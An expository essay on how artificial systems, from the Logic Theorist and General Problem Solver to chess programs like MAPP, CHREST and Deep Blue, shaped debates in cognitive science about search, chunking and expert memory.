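# How artificial systems have shifted debates in the science of mind

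## Building a machine as an argument about the mind

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience and philosophy. Since the mid-1950s, its researchers have built machines that perform mental tasks such as proving theorems, and have used the machines' successes and failures to argue for conclusions about people. The best-known cases are the chess programs, a small network that learned English past tenses in 1986, and today's language models, which are networks that learn to predict text, usually the next word or piece of a word. In each case people argued about what the machine could do and, more persistently, about what its abilities had to do with human minds.

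The practice of building a machine as an argument about the mind began with the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in elementary logic. Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation wrote it with Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Newell's interest was psychological, and the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) date his use of computer simulation as the key tool for understanding the human mind to the autumn of 1955. A theorem-prover could count as psychology because of what American psychologists of the day accepted as evidence.

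### What behaviourists would accept

Behaviourism, the leading school in American psychology between the wars and for some years after, restricted the science to stimuli and responses that an outside observer could record. A rat's turn in a maze met this standard. What a person said about solving a puzzle could be recorded as speech, but not accepted as a description of his thoughts. Earlier psychologists had relied on such descriptions, and had no way to settle the matter when observers in two laboratories disagreed about their own experience. Explanations by ideas and purposes also looked circular, because they seemed to assume a smaller person inside the head who did the thinking.

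The behaviourist ban on appealing to inner processes was never complete. Hergenhahn (2000), in *Cognitive Psychology*, notes that Clark Hull and Edward Tolman, behaviourists of the 1930s and 1940s, were willing to postulate events between stimulus and response, mainly physiological for Hull and mainly cognitive for Tolman. The Gestalt psychologists, who studied perception and problem solving as organised wholes, opposed the behaviourists throughout. None of them had a way to describe an inner process exactly enough for anyone to work out what behaviour it would produce.

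In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) connected the behaviourists' picture of the brain as a passive switchboard with the long struggle against vitalism, the doctrine that living things run on some force outside physics. They thought the computer supplied an alternative to this picture. A computer is plainly a mechanism, yet its response to an input depends on stored strategies, which can be elaborate. Words such as "purpose" and "insight" could now refer to parts of a program that critics could inspect.

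### The Logic Theorist at work

The problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. Its second chapter concerns statements built with "or", "not" and "implies", and is about as difficult as high-school geometry. A proof starts from axioms and proceeds by a few rules. One rule lets the prover substitute any expression for a variable throughout a formula. Another, detachment, lets the prover conclude B from A and "A implies B". The rules determine which steps are legal but not which are useful, and there are far too many legal sequences to try them all.

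The program therefore relied on selective search. Search means working out the consequences of possible steps before choosing one, and a heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens the search but may miss a solution. The Logic Theorist's main heuristic was to work backwards from the theorem to be proved. It also ran a quick similarity test, which compared features such as the number of variables in two formulas and left only about a tenth of the stored theorems as candidates for substitution.

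Newell and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the theorem "p implies p". The program's memory holds the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and an earlier theorem, "p implies (p or p)".

1. The program first tries substitution, looking for a stored formula that becomes "p implies p" when new expressions replace its variables. No stored formula is similar enough, so the method fails.
2. It turns to detachment and looks for a theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)", because a proof of A would then finish the job. By rewriting another stored theorem it obtains "p implies (p implies p)". The new subproblem is to prove p alone. But p stands for any statement at all, true or false, so this is a dead end.
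3. Later it tries chaining. If "a implies b" and "b implies c" both hold, so does "a implies c". The stored theorem "p implies (p or p)" supplies the first link, which leaves "(p or p) implies p" to prove.
4. It applies substitution to this new subproblem and finds the axiom. The proof is complete.

The program ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, which performed about 15,000 operations a second, and proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, one proof was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's own, and the three men tried to publish their results with the program as a co-author.

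The program's failures were at least as useful to psychology as its successes. The program stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. When the experimenters erased the stored theorems and presented Theorem 2.12 alone, the program failed to prove it, though it had previously done so in about ten seconds. They then restored one earlier theorem as a hint, and the program found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. Extra theorems could also slow it down. Theorem 2.48 took 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems in memory but about 15 with only the axioms and one theorem, because the fuller memory led to more dead ends. People also depend on hints and on the order of problems, and experience can lead them to try the wrong approach, an effect psychologists call "set".

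These resemblances are real but loose. Newell and colleagues remarked that they could hardly have avoided the effects of set, because any search must examine possibilities in some order. If so, many quite different search programs would show the same effects, so the effects are weak evidence that this program works as people do. The researchers also had not yet tested people on the same problems. They had written the program to prove theorems, convinced that only methods close to human ones would work, and they said that many of its details probably matched nothing in human thought.

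### Differences, goals and thinking aloud

Their next major program, the General Problem Solver, was designed to imitate people. Its method, means-ends analysis, starts by comparing the current state with the goal. The program picks a difference, looks up in a table an operator (a permitted action) that reduces that kind of difference, and applies it. If the operator can't be applied yet, meeting its conditions becomes a subgoal, and the program repeats the procedure for that subgoal.

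The programmer Kjellerstrand demonstrates the method with an everyday problem that takes several levels to solve. A parent has to get a son to school. Driving would remove the distance, but the car's battery is dead. A repair shop can install a new one if the parent explains the problem and pays. Explaining the problem requires a telephone call, which requires the shop's number. Working back up from the last requirement gives the plan: look up the number, telephone, explain the problem, pay, let the shop install the battery, and drive to school.

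The logic problems had the same form. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* takes an example from the pair's 1972 book, in which the task is to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". R is on the wrong side, so the first operator swaps the two halves. The other half contains "implies" where the goal has "or", so a second operator rewrites "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q". A final swap puts P and Q in the right order.

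To find out whether people proceed in this way, Newell and Simon asked them to talk while they worked. Waterman and Newell describe this technique, protocol analysis, in which the researcher transcribes what the subject says while attempting a problem and infers the steps of thought from the transcript. Newell and colleagues argued that thinking aloud is as much behaviour as circling an answer on a test, though a behaviourist might consider it introspection under a new name. The subject simply produces remarks, without offering a theory of his own mind. The program could print a trace, a list of every goal it set and every method it tried, and the researchers could compare this with the transcript to see whether the steps matched.

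In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) examined a comparison that Newell and Simon had published in 1961 between a trace of their program, the General Problem Solver, and a human subject's behaviour on the same task. The trace accounted for the subject's behaviour with five exceptions. In one, a rule allowed the subject to go from "A and B" to either A or B. He drew both conclusions together, while the program took a separate cycle for each. In another, he saw that he should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression, and went back to correct the earlier step. The program applied the rule to the current expression, and Newell and Simon acknowledged that it contained nothing corresponding to his correction. They still thought the program was "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking.

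### A theory precise enough to run

Newell and colleagues made a larger claim, that a psychological theory should take the form of a program. They argued that a program relates to a person's problem solving as a differential equation relates to the electrical circuit it describes. The program specifies what the system will do in given circumstances, and the computer works out the consequences. They denied that they were comparing circuits with nerve cells. A program with a missing step stops or goes wrong, so running it can reveal a gap that might never be noticed in a verbal theory.

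*Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures* (Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly, 2015) gives a later example of the problems vagueness can hide. Two psychologists had explained in words why chess experts recall positions from real games better than random arrangements of pieces. When Gobet turned the explanation into a program, its recall ranged from 10% to 100% for both kinds of position, depending on the settings, so almost any experimental result would have agreed with it. Gobet has a rival theory and may have translated the explanation unfairly, a possibility the paper acknowledges. But the objection to the verbal account is that many different programs fit it.

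In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would be programs or statements about programs, but this did not happen. Gobet and colleagues found in 2015 that verbal theories were still dominant even in research on expert memory, where simulation has been unusually popular.

### What the programs left out

In 1963 Ulric Neisser, a psychologist sympathetic to the study of inner processes, objected that existing programs lacked three features of human thinking. Human thinking, he argued, is part of a lifelong process of growth, begins in close association with feelings that never quite disappear, and nearly always serves several motives at once. The programs pursued a single goal and had little or no history. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) quotes his objections in full.

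Simon accepted the description and argued that the gap could be closed with the same kinds of parts. A system that does one thing at a time can still serve many needs if its goals wait in a queue, or if a single goal carries many conditions, such as a dinner that must be cooked, legally bought and eaten with a knife and fork. He linked emotion to an interrupt mechanism, a process that monitors for danger, hunger or alarming memories and, when one becomes urgent, sets aside the current goal and installs another. This account predicts that emotion should fade as a situation becomes familiar, just as a practised cyclist breaks off a conversation to attend to the road far less often than a novice does.

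The proposal is ingenious, but by the standard Simon had helped to set, it was not yet demonstrated. He argued it in prose and pointed to only rudimentary versions of the mechanisms in working programs. He also left Neisser's first objection, about growth, to another paper. A quarter of a century later, Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, still treated means-ends analysis as a general description of how human cognition is organised, but found that the framework needed an addition to explain why performance varies and why people improve with practice.

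Dreyfus made a different objection. RAND had hired him as a consultant, through his brother Stuart, to evaluate its work on artificial intelligence, and Brey (2001) recounts that Newell and Simon vigorously criticised his pessimistic report. Part of Dreyfus's case was about insight, the grasp of what matters in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a planning program that first ignored the inessential features of a logic problem and then filled in the details. They had sorted its twelve operators into eight essential and four inessential ones themselves. Dreyfus argued that this sorting was the insight, and that people had supplied it before the program began work.

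Dreyfus's argument about context started from a chess player's transcript. The player says he notices an undefended rook, and only then starts to count out moves. Dreyfus held that the whole board, at the fringe of the player's awareness, had drawn his eye to the rook, and that examining the pieces one by one would not have had the same effect. Translation programs had run into a related problem, because the right word often depends on the surrounding text.

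In a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert of MIT accused Dreyfus of pervasive technical errors and said his account of why machines could play checkers but not chess was a muddle. Despite Dreyfus's doubts, computers now play chess and translate, though mostly by methods that look little like the General Problem Solver.

Dreyfus's criticism of the evidence about people holds up better. When the program's trace contained steps that the subject never mentioned, Newell and Simon supposed that he had taken them without comment or without awareness. They may have been right, but if every missing step counts as an unconscious one, the transcript can no longer count as evidence against the program. Dreyfus went too far in comparing the five exceptions to five objects that violate Galileo's law of falling bodies, since new theories usually have anomalies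 and no verbal theory of the time was open to a line-by-line check. But he was right that exceptions need to be explained, not just called minor.

### Rules, networks and levels

Dreyfus suspected that brains process information quite differently from a step-by-step program. Other researchers were already building machines based on that suspicion. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother contrast this school, which took learning as its model of intelligence and used statistics, with the one that took problem solving as its model and used logic.

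The first school works with symbolic rules, which are explicit instructions that apply to every member of a category. The rule "add -ed to a verb", for example, applies as readily to a newly invented verb as to "walk".

The second school works with neural networks, systems of simple connected units whose connection strengths, or weights, change with training on examples. Thomas and McClelland, in *Connectionist models of cognition*, set out the arithmetic. Each unit has a level of activity. A receiving unit multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and turns the sum into its own activity. In the simplest form of training, the change in each weight is

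learning rate × (target activity − actual activity) × activity of the sending unit.

Suppose two units with activities 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 0.4 and −0.2, and the third outputs the sum, 0.3. If the target output is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weights rise by 0.07 and 0.035, and the same input now yields about 0.39. Thousands of such adjustments, over many examples, bring the output close to the target. Networks with intermediate layers need a further procedure, backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the final error and adjusts the weight in the direction that reduces it. Such a network can learn to form the past tense by adding "-ed" without anyone writing that rule into it, and the tendency is then spread across its weights. Connectionism is the view that networks of this kind explain cognition better than operations on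 symbols do.

Another disagreement, much older than computers, is about where knowledge comes from. Nativists hold that an ability such as grammar needs inborn knowledge specific to it, while empiricists hold that general learning from experience is enough. But no learner starts with nothing. The numbers 2, 4, 8 may continue with 16, if each number doubles the last, or with 14, if the steps grow by two, and the data fit both rules. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Networks have such biases too, from their wiring and their training procedure. Nativists and empiricists therefore disagree about how much bias people are born with, and how specific it is to the ability in dispute.

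In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr gave the field its usual way of sorting explanations, by distinguishing what a system computes, the steps it uses and the hardware it runs on. A shop till and a child with a pencil can add the same prices, perhaps by different steps and certainly on different hardware. Newell and colleagues had already placed their theory at the level of steps and left the brain's hardware to others. Thomas and McClelland report a standing challenge to separating steps from hardware: people must act in real time, and any given hardware makes some computations much easier than others, so human thought probably favours computations that neurons do well.

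### Three claims a builder may make

Someone who builds a working program may claim that a task *can* be done the program's way, that it can *only* be done that way, or that *people* do it that way. Each claim needs different evidence, and the Logic Theorist supports some of them better than others.

It established the first. A working system is an existence proof that a task can be done in a certain way, and this one showed that simple, wholly mechanical steps, suitably organised, are enough to discover proofs, which was a new result in 1956.

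The second claim was soon refuted. Newell and colleagues had argued that the only fully specified alternative, exhaustive search, would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that their program proved in minutes. The logician Hao Wang reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) that an IBM 704 had proved 220 theorems of the same kind in three minutes. Dreyfus noted that Wang's program proved all 52 of the original theorems in under five minutes and used no heuristics. Wang's method was more systematic than either selective or exhaustive search.

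Whether Wang's result also damaged the third claim depends on what the programs were for. A contributor to *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (2011), a discussion among logicians, observed that Wang wanted an algorithm for finding proofs, while Newell and Simon wanted to know how people might go about it. A program that finds proofs faster than people do does not refute a theory of how people find them. But Newell and colleagues had counted their program's success as strong confirmation of their theory partly because no rival had been shown to work, and Wang's result removed that reason. The evidence from hints, blind alleys and transcripts remained, with its exceptions. Yet by 1964 Newell and Simon were writing of a growing body of evidence that the brain's elementary processes closely resemble those in a computer's instruction codes. Dreyfus concluded that this evidence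 consisted of the programs themselves.

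## Chess players, memory and the first simulations of skill

Few people practise logic proofs for years, so the makers of the Logic Theorist had no ready supply of experts to compare it with. Chess has many experts, and *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) lists other advantages for psychologists. The rules are easy to express in mathematics or in a program, and large collections of recorded games show which positions players meet. The Elo rating, calculated from a player's results against other rated players, measures skill on a fine scale. In 1973 Simon and the psychologist William Chase compared chess to the geneticist's fruit fly. Geneticists had learned a great deal by studying the same few organisms, and Simon and Chase argued that psychologists similarly needed standard tasks around which their findings could accumulate.

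Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, chose chess because its moves and goal are sharply defined, and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Most people also think that good chess requires thought, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that thinking could be mechanised or to narrow what they meant by the word.

### Every move, or only the plausible ones

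A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to roughly 1,000 positions, and a 40-move game can go about 10^120 ways. A computer checking a million of these a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon's program would look only a few moves ahead and estimate which side was better off. His rough formula counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It subtracts half a point for each weakness in the pawns and adds a tenth for each legal move. A side that is a knight ahead, with one extra pawn weakness and five more legal moves than its opponent, scores 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.

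The program chooses each move on the assumption that the opponent will always find the best reply. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that scores +1.

Shannon described two ways to organise the search. A type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. Three moves by each side produce about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes to evaluate even at a millionth of a second each. It would also stop in the middle of an exchange of queens, when one side is a queen ahead only until the other recaptures. A type B program follows forceful lines until the position is quiet, and screens the moves beforehand to avoid examining pointless ones.

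Shannon preferred type B because it was efficient. He thought a computer should calculate more than people do, rather than copy them, because it is fast and accurate but poor at recognition. But he noticed that both designs lacked a master's knowledge of "hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations", which directs the master's calculation towards promising lines.

If each chess position allows 30 legal moves, two moves by each side lead to 810,000 positions. *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1988, a reprint of their 1958 paper) describes a program that searched to this depth and scored positions by material and mobility. Nobody can examine so many positions in the few minutes available for a move, so Newell, Shaw and Simon concluded that people must ignore nearly all the legal moves. The Logic Theorist likewise tried only a small fraction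 of the legal steps in a proof.

Early results also favoured selection, though not conclusively. UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) give figures for two programs that looked four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side). A type A program at Los Alamos took 12 minutes on a reduced board of 36 squares and beat weak players. A type B program on an IBM 704 took 8 minutes on the full board and played like a passable amateur, but its computer ran nearly four times as fast.

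The magazine Dr. Dobb's describes Newell, Shaw and Simon's program as the first designed to imitate human grandmasters. It worked from a list of goals, such as keeping the material balance and controlling the centre. For each goal, the program generated moves that would serve it, and it analysed only those moves.

### The same amount of search, better moves

The best evidence about how people search for a chess move came from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who published his study in 1946. He asked players ranging from amateurs to grandmasters to choose a move while thinking aloud. Shannon reports one master's analysis, which covered 16 variations and only 44 positions. Grandmasters seldom examined more than 100 continuations before deciding.

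So far this supported selective search, but de Groot found no clear difference between grandmasters and good amateurs in how many positions they examined or how far ahead they looked. The grandmasters chose better moves, decided sooner and took less time to orient themselves in a position. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet repeats de Groot's judgement that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

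Rules of thumb that reduce 810,000 positions to 50 may explain how people can play chess at all. But if an amateur and a grandmaster both examine about 50 positions, something else has to explain why the grandmaster examines the right ones. Dreyfus had raised a similar problem when he asked what makes a player notice an undefended rook before starting to calculate.

De Groot looked to perception to explain chess skill. He showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, removed it, and asked them to rebuild it. His grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after at most five seconds, and his weakest player about half.

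### Five seconds at the board

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a class A player (a good amateur) and a beginner. They took positions from published games, with 24 to 26 pieces in the middle game and 12 to 15 in the endgame. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. Chase and Simon also made random boards by scattering the pieces of real positions over the squares.

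| First attempt after five seconds | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces correct, middle game | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Pieces correct, endgame | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Average number of groups recalled, middle game | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Average pieces in the first group, middle game | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

On the random boards the master's advantage vanished. All three players placed fewer pieces than the beginner had placed on real positions. Chase and Simon concluded that the master's short-term memory was ordinary, and that he did well on real positions because he saw them as a few chunks, which are familiar patterns that a person stores and recalls as single units. Someone with room for five chunks can remember 20 pieces if each chunk contains four.

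The master's score of 16 pieces was well below the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's best players had managed. The master complained that some positions looked unreasonable and that others came from the middle of an exchange. When Chase and Simon used nine positions from a book of chess puzzles instead, his score rose from 62% to 81%, the class A player's from 34% to 49% and the beginner's from 18% to 33%. The master recognised four of the nine games, but he scored only slightly higher on those (83%) than on the others (79%).

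Chase and Simon looked for the boundaries between chunks by running a second task in which players copied a position that stayed in view. Players usually placed pieces less than two seconds apart until they looked back at the original, and then paused for about three seconds. The experimenters therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds in the memory task as a boundary between chunks. They tested this idea by examining how consecutively placed pieces were related. Pieces placed in quick succession tended to defend each other, stand on adjacent squares, and match in colour and type. Pieces separated by a long pause shared these relations at rates much closer to chance. Three-quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three stereotyped kinds: chains of pawns, castled kings, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

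Chase and Simon found that a chess master recalled more chunks than weaker players, as well as larger ones. If everyone's short-term memory has the same capacity, only the size of the chunks should differ. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures, or fill gaps from his general knowledge of chess so accurately that his guesses looked like memories.

### A program with a stock of patterns

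In 1973, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin turned part of this theory into a program called MAPP. It sorted inputs with a discrimination net, a branching series of tests like the questions in a game of twenty questions. One test might check for a white king on g1, the next for a rook beside it on f1, and others for the pawns in front. A group of pieces that passed every test would reach a stored pattern for a castled king. In its learning phase, the program added branches to the net as it processed patterns.

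According to the Chess Programming Wiki, a program that simulated eye movements gave MAPP the piece on which a player's gaze would rest. MAPP then sorted the surrounding pieces through the net and, if it found a familiar pattern, put a symbol for that pattern into short-term memory, which could hold up to seven symbols. To rebuild the position, MAPP used the net in reverse to turn each symbol back into pieces on particular squares.

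MAPP remembered more than class A players but less than masters, and it tended to place the same groups of pieces as people did. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results to estimate that it would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns to match a master. Later writers usually quote 50,000. The estimate gives only an order of magnitude, and it depends on assumptions built into the program about how people store patterns. But the experiments alone had given no number, because nobody can count the patterns in a player's head.

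Simon and Chase compared the figure of 50,000 chunks with the vocabulary of a competent English speaker and thought it would take at least ten years to acquire. The theory's learning rate cannot explain this by itself, because at about eight seconds per chunk, learning them all would take only 111 hours. Gobet later proposed that players must also learn which moves and plans go with the patterns, and build the links between them.

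Dennis Holding, a psychologist who became the theory's main critic, thought the number far too high. He argued that if players store a pattern without its colour and exact location, they can use the same chunk anywhere on the board, and 2,500 chunks might be enough. Gobet and Simon (1996) tested this in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* by showing players mirror images of real positions. Reflection preserves the relations among the pieces but moves them to other squares, so on Holding's assumption it should not affect recall. Players remembered the reflected positions less well, which indicates that they store location too.

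### Corrections from players and programs

Other experiments exposed faults in the chunking theory. If storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes eight seconds, a player who sees a board for five seconds has only the symbols in short-term memory, which a distracting task should erase. Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position, and gave some of them another task during the wait. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Even finding the best move in a different position did little harm. Strong players can also look at four or five boards in succession and then rebuild much of each, far more than seven small chunks could hold. *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, a later paper on chess memory, accepts that these findings proved parts of the original model wrong.

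Chunks also turned out to be larger than the six or seven pieces that Chase and Simon had set as the limit. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) reports chunks of up to 17 pieces on average for masters and grandmasters, from an experiment in which players rebuilt positions on a computer screen. It attributes the difference to players in the original experiment picking up pieces by the handful, so that the size of a hand limited the size of a chunk. That may not fully explain the difference, because Chase and Simon reported the same results when they repeated their experiment with spoken and written answers, which require no handling of pieces.

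Simply allowing bigger chunks would have created another difficulty. An exact arrangement of 15 pieces rarely recurs, so a player would need to memorise an enormous number of them to recognise one in a new game. Gobet and Simon proposed the template, a large chunk with a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. For example, positions from one opening may share a pawn structure but differ in where a knight stands. The pawns belong to the core, and the knight's square goes into a slot. Slots may also hold plans and likely moves.

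The program CHREST, which Gobet began in the early 1990s, learns templates by itself. Like MAPP, it grows a discrimination net, but where several branches below a point test for the same kind of piece or the same square, it creates a slot for that information. Adding a branch still takes about eight seconds of simulated time, but filling a slot takes less than one. A player can therefore keep a whole board in mind as one template with its slots filled, which explains both the resistance to distraction and the recall of several boards. *A Computer Model of Chess Memory* presents an early version that simulated recall of real and random positions, of several boards in succession, and of mirror-image positions.

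The original experiment on random boards needed correcting. Chase and Simon's finding that masters recall these boards no better than weaker players had entered most textbooks of cognitive psychology, although it rested on three players and a handful of boards. The logic of the net suggests that masters should do slightly better, because a random board will sometimes contain a familiar pattern by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will find more of them. An experimenter cannot remove half of a master's chunks, but a programmer can run the same program with a large net and a small one. When Gobet and Simon did so, the larger net recalled more of the random positions.

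A review of about a dozen experiments with people found that stronger chess players generally recalled more of a randomly arranged board after seeing it for up to ten seconds, though most of the experiments were too small for the difference to reach statistical significance. With five seconds to look, masters placed 5.5 pieces on average and the weakest players 2.6.

The small size of this advantage matters as much as its existence. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch had proposed that experts hold information in a well-practised memory structure, which for chess might be a mental board of 64 squares. Someone with such a board should remember far more than 5.5 randomly placed pieces. Gobet, who is again judging a rival to his own theory, acknowledges that theirs can also be read as saying that players store patterns instead of single pieces, and that this reading fits the data. The theory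 is then hard to distinguish from the chunking theory.

A study of blindfold chess by Pertti Saariluoma supports the same conclusion. He dictated moves to players who could not see a board. After 15 moves, masters could still say where nearly every piece stood, whether the moves came from real games or were random but legal. When the moves were random and illegal, masters placed less than 20% of the pieces correctly. Random legal moves change the starting position slowly and leave many familiar groups of pieces intact for a while, whereas illegal moves soon break them up.

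### Recognition or search

Holding argued that the chunking theory had confused remembering a position with playing it well. In his view, masters win because they search further, judge the resulting positions better and know more general principles. He objected that most of Chase and Simon's chunks consisted of pawns, and that pawn formations suggest few moves. He thought recognition could at best supply the first move of a line, not the analysis that follows. He and a colleague had also found that stronger players chose better moves than weaker players in random positions, even though they remembered those positions no better.

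Gobet and Simon replied that recognition occurs throughout the search. A player imagines a move, pictures the new position, recognises patterns in it, and gets ideas for the next move. A memory test on the starting position therefore does not measure everything that recognition contributes. As for pawns, whole books explain which plans suit which pawn structures. Saariluoma had found that masters often chose a familiar way to force checkmate over a shorter, unusual one, as they would if patterns were prompting their moves.

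This reply answers the objection about first moves. But if recognition helps at every step, it can also help a master search further, so evidence that masters do so no longer counts against the theory. The useful question is then how much further masters search than weaker players.

De Groot had tested too few players to establish whether stronger players look further ahead. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) reports an experiment in which 48 Swiss players thought aloud about one of his positions. Masters searched to an average depth of 5.0 plies, experts (the level below master) to 4.6, class A players to 3.7 and class B players to 2.9. Depth rose by about 0.6 plies for every 200 rating points, close to the 0.5 that Charness had found with other positions. So Holding was right that stronger players look further ahead. But the masters did not examine reliably more positions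 in total, and they considered fewer first moves, 3.2 on average against 6.5 for class A players. The deepest line, 23 plies, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that he did not know when to stop because he could not judge the positions he was reaching.

Gobet also calculated how well a player's rating predicted the quality of the chosen move. Rating accounted for 29% of the variation, and for 18% after he controlled for differences in search. Something besides search therefore separates strong players from weak ones, though the experiment did not measure recognition directly and used only one position.

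The trend may reverse among the very best players. Saariluoma's masters examined 52 positions on average, while his international master and grandmaster examined 23 and looked less far ahead. Gobet's explanation is that patterns make deep search easier, because they suggest moves quickly, but also less necessary, because they supply judgements of positions. A verbal theory cannot determine which effect will be larger. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* presents a program that combines the two, and in its simulations average search depth increases slightly with skill. When the program has 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's supply in this model, templates suggest 62% of the moves it considers, simpler chunks 23% and general rules of thumb 15%.

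Time pressure should hurt a player who relies on search more than one who relies on recognition, so it offers another test. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared games between the same top grandmasters at two speeds. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 with less than 30 seconds. Chabris and Hearst considered this increase substantial and concluded that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet replied that a rise of 36.5% is small for a sixfold cut in thinking time. Neither interpretation is secure, because the number of positions grows so fast with depth. If a player could examine only a sixth as many positions, he would lose only about half a ply of depth if he examined all 30 legal moves at every turn, and about 1.6 plies if he examined three.

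Newer evidence has strengthened the case that stronger players look further ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden and colleagues studied a simpler game, in which players try to line up four pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns. They wrote a program that searches selectively and scores positions by simple features. They adjusted its settings until its choices resembled a particular player's, then used it to estimate how far ahead that player had looked. Estimated depth increased with skill, in the laboratory and among a much larger group who played on their phones. Stronger players also remembered and rebuilt positions more accurately, as de Groot's stronger players had.

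The estimate assumes that people search roughly as the program does, and recognition may matter less in a game with so few kinds of pattern than it does in chess. But the researchers also checked the program against response times and eye movements, which it predicted with some success. Unlike de Groot and Gobet, they did not have to rely on players to mention every move they considered.

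## From Deep Blue to AlphaZero: machines that outplay people

The makers of MAPP and CHREST wanted to explain how people play chess. Most programmers who wanted to beat human players used type A, the design Shannon had liked less, which examines every move to a fixed depth. On 11 May 1997 a machine from this tradition, IBM's Deep Blue, won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½.

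### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue searched a tree of moves and replies using Shannon's method, now called minimax, which assumes the best play from both sides. Programmers after Shannon added alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result. In Shannon's example, one of White's possible moves guarantees a score of +1. If the program then finds a Black reply to another possible move that leaves White with −7, it can reject that move without examining Black's other replies, because White already has a better option.

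IBM's team tuned Deep Blue's scoring of positions by hand. Murray Campbell, the team's AI specialist, recalls in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that grandmasters played against the machine to find weaknesses, which the team then tried to correct. Some of its chess knowledge was built into custom chips, and *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) puts their number at 480. By 1997 Deep Blue searched between 100 million and 200 million positions a second. It could look six to eight moves ahead for each side, and 20 or more in some positions.

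### What the win refuted

Ensmenger quotes Simon's remark that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". This assumes that only something like human thought can play master chess, and Deep Blue refuted that assumption. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had shared it, concluded that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

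Six games are a small sample, and IBM declined a rematch. But the refutation no longer depends on them, because today's best engines are far stronger than Deep Blue, as Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) note in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*

People disagreed about why the machine had won. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives two opposed answers. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited brute calculation, and added that Kasparov had prepared poorly. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata credited chess knowledge. They estimated that pruning left Deep Blue with only four or five moves to consider at each ply. Each extra ply therefore multiplied the work by four or five, so doubling the machine's speed after its 1996 loss to Kasparov let it search only about half a ply deeper. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters watching saw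 a marked change in its play. Simon and Munakata attributed this to a large library of openings, better scoring, and an ability to weigh features according to the position. A bishop, for example, may be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

Simon and Munakata had to infer much of this from the games, but Campbell's later account supports them, since his team had doubled the speed and also enabled the chips to detect more patterns. Their argument explains why the 1997 machine was better than the 1996 one, but it doesn't show that the machine played the way a human does. By their own figures, Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes, while a human player almost never examines more than 1,000 branches.

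Dreyfus and others had used chess as an example of a task in which human intuition beats calculation by rules. Gobet (1997), in *Can Deep Blue™ make us happy?*, replied that computers had now shown how limited expert intuition is. His most precise evidence came from endgames, where computers can work out perfect play and store it in a database. With king and queen against king and rook, world-class grandmasters make errors that lengthen the win to about four times what is necessary. Textbook authors, who can move the pieces and have no clock, still take about twice as long as necessary.

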